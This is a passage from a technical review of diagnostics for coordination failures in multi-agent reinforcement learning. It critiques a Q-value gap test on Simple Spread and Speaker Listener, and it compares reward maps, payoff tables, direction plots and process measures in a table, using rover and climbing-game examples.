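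**Mixing local and shared rewards.** Gross and colleagues varied the reward in two-agent Simple Spread from fully shared to fully local in steps of 10%. For separately trained agents, genetic search with the filter found the lowest average reward at every step. Its advantage over random testing shrank from 11.2 points with a fully shared reward to 1.3 with a fully local one, but the rewards also shrank towards zero. When the agents shared a network, no method was best at every step.

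Simple Spread is a mild test of what happens when agents have different incentives. Its local reward is a penalty of 1 for each collision. With two agents, every collision penalises both equally, so their incentives agree even when the reward is fully local. A local reward for individual achievements, such as the rovers' P, could make the agents expect very different returns for reasons unrelated to coordination.

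Agents can also disagree about expected returns because they observe different things. In Speaker Listener, the speaker observes which landmark is the target and the listener observes where the landmarks are, so their expected returns can reasonably differ. When agents share a network, only different observations can cause a gap between their expected returns. The strongest results may therefore come partly from starting states that are difficult.

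Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward doesn't prove a coordination failure. They did find more collisions in failed episodes of Simple Spread with two agents, 48% compared with 22% in other episodes when the agents trained separately. But the gap explains individual failures less well than they suggest. In one of their examples, two agents expected rewards of about −40, 4.5 apart, but received −83, so their disagreement was small compared with their shared error.

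### What each diagnostic needs and can find

The table compares the diagnostics by what a designer must have before using them.

| Diagnostic | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward map | A way to score altered situations, but no trained agents | Misaligned or insensitive rewards | Better results that need a joint move |
| Payoff table | The score for every joint choice | Shadowed choices and tied solutions | Which solution the learners will reach |
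| Direction plot | A small payoff table and a model of the learning rule | Where learning will lead | Problems with many agents or choices |
| Process measures | Records of trained agents and a definition of conflict | Duplicated or wasted work | Why the agents behave that way |
| Q-value gap | Trained agents, their separate value estimates and a simulator for the tests | Starting states in which agents expect different returns | Agents that agree on a poor result |

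The need for access to value estimates is a significant restriction. MAPPO's agents normally share one value network that estimates the worth of a whole situation, so they have no separate estimates to compare. An outside supplier may also reveal only what its agents do. Process measures still work in that case because they need only a record of behaviour.

The diagnostics respond differently to the two rovers and the climbing game. When both rovers learn from P and settle at site A, each expects 10, so their Q-value gap is zero. A count of duplicate visits reveals the problem, and an alignment map shows that the reward caused it. When the agents in the climbing game settle on Y, each expects 7 and receives 7. The gap is again zero, but there is no duplicated work and the alignment map shows no fault. Of the five diagnostics, only those that use the payoffs for joint choices can reveal that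 the agents missed a payoff of 11.

For larger problems, a designer with a simulator could search for such missed results by changing two agents at once. From (Y, Y), both agents can change in four ways, and one of these joint changes raises the score to 11. But the number of changes to check grows quickly. With thirty rovers and ten alternatives each, every situation has 300 single-agent changes, 43,500 changes by pairs and about 4 million by groups of three. The designer would have to limit the search to agents whose tasks are likely to depend on one another.
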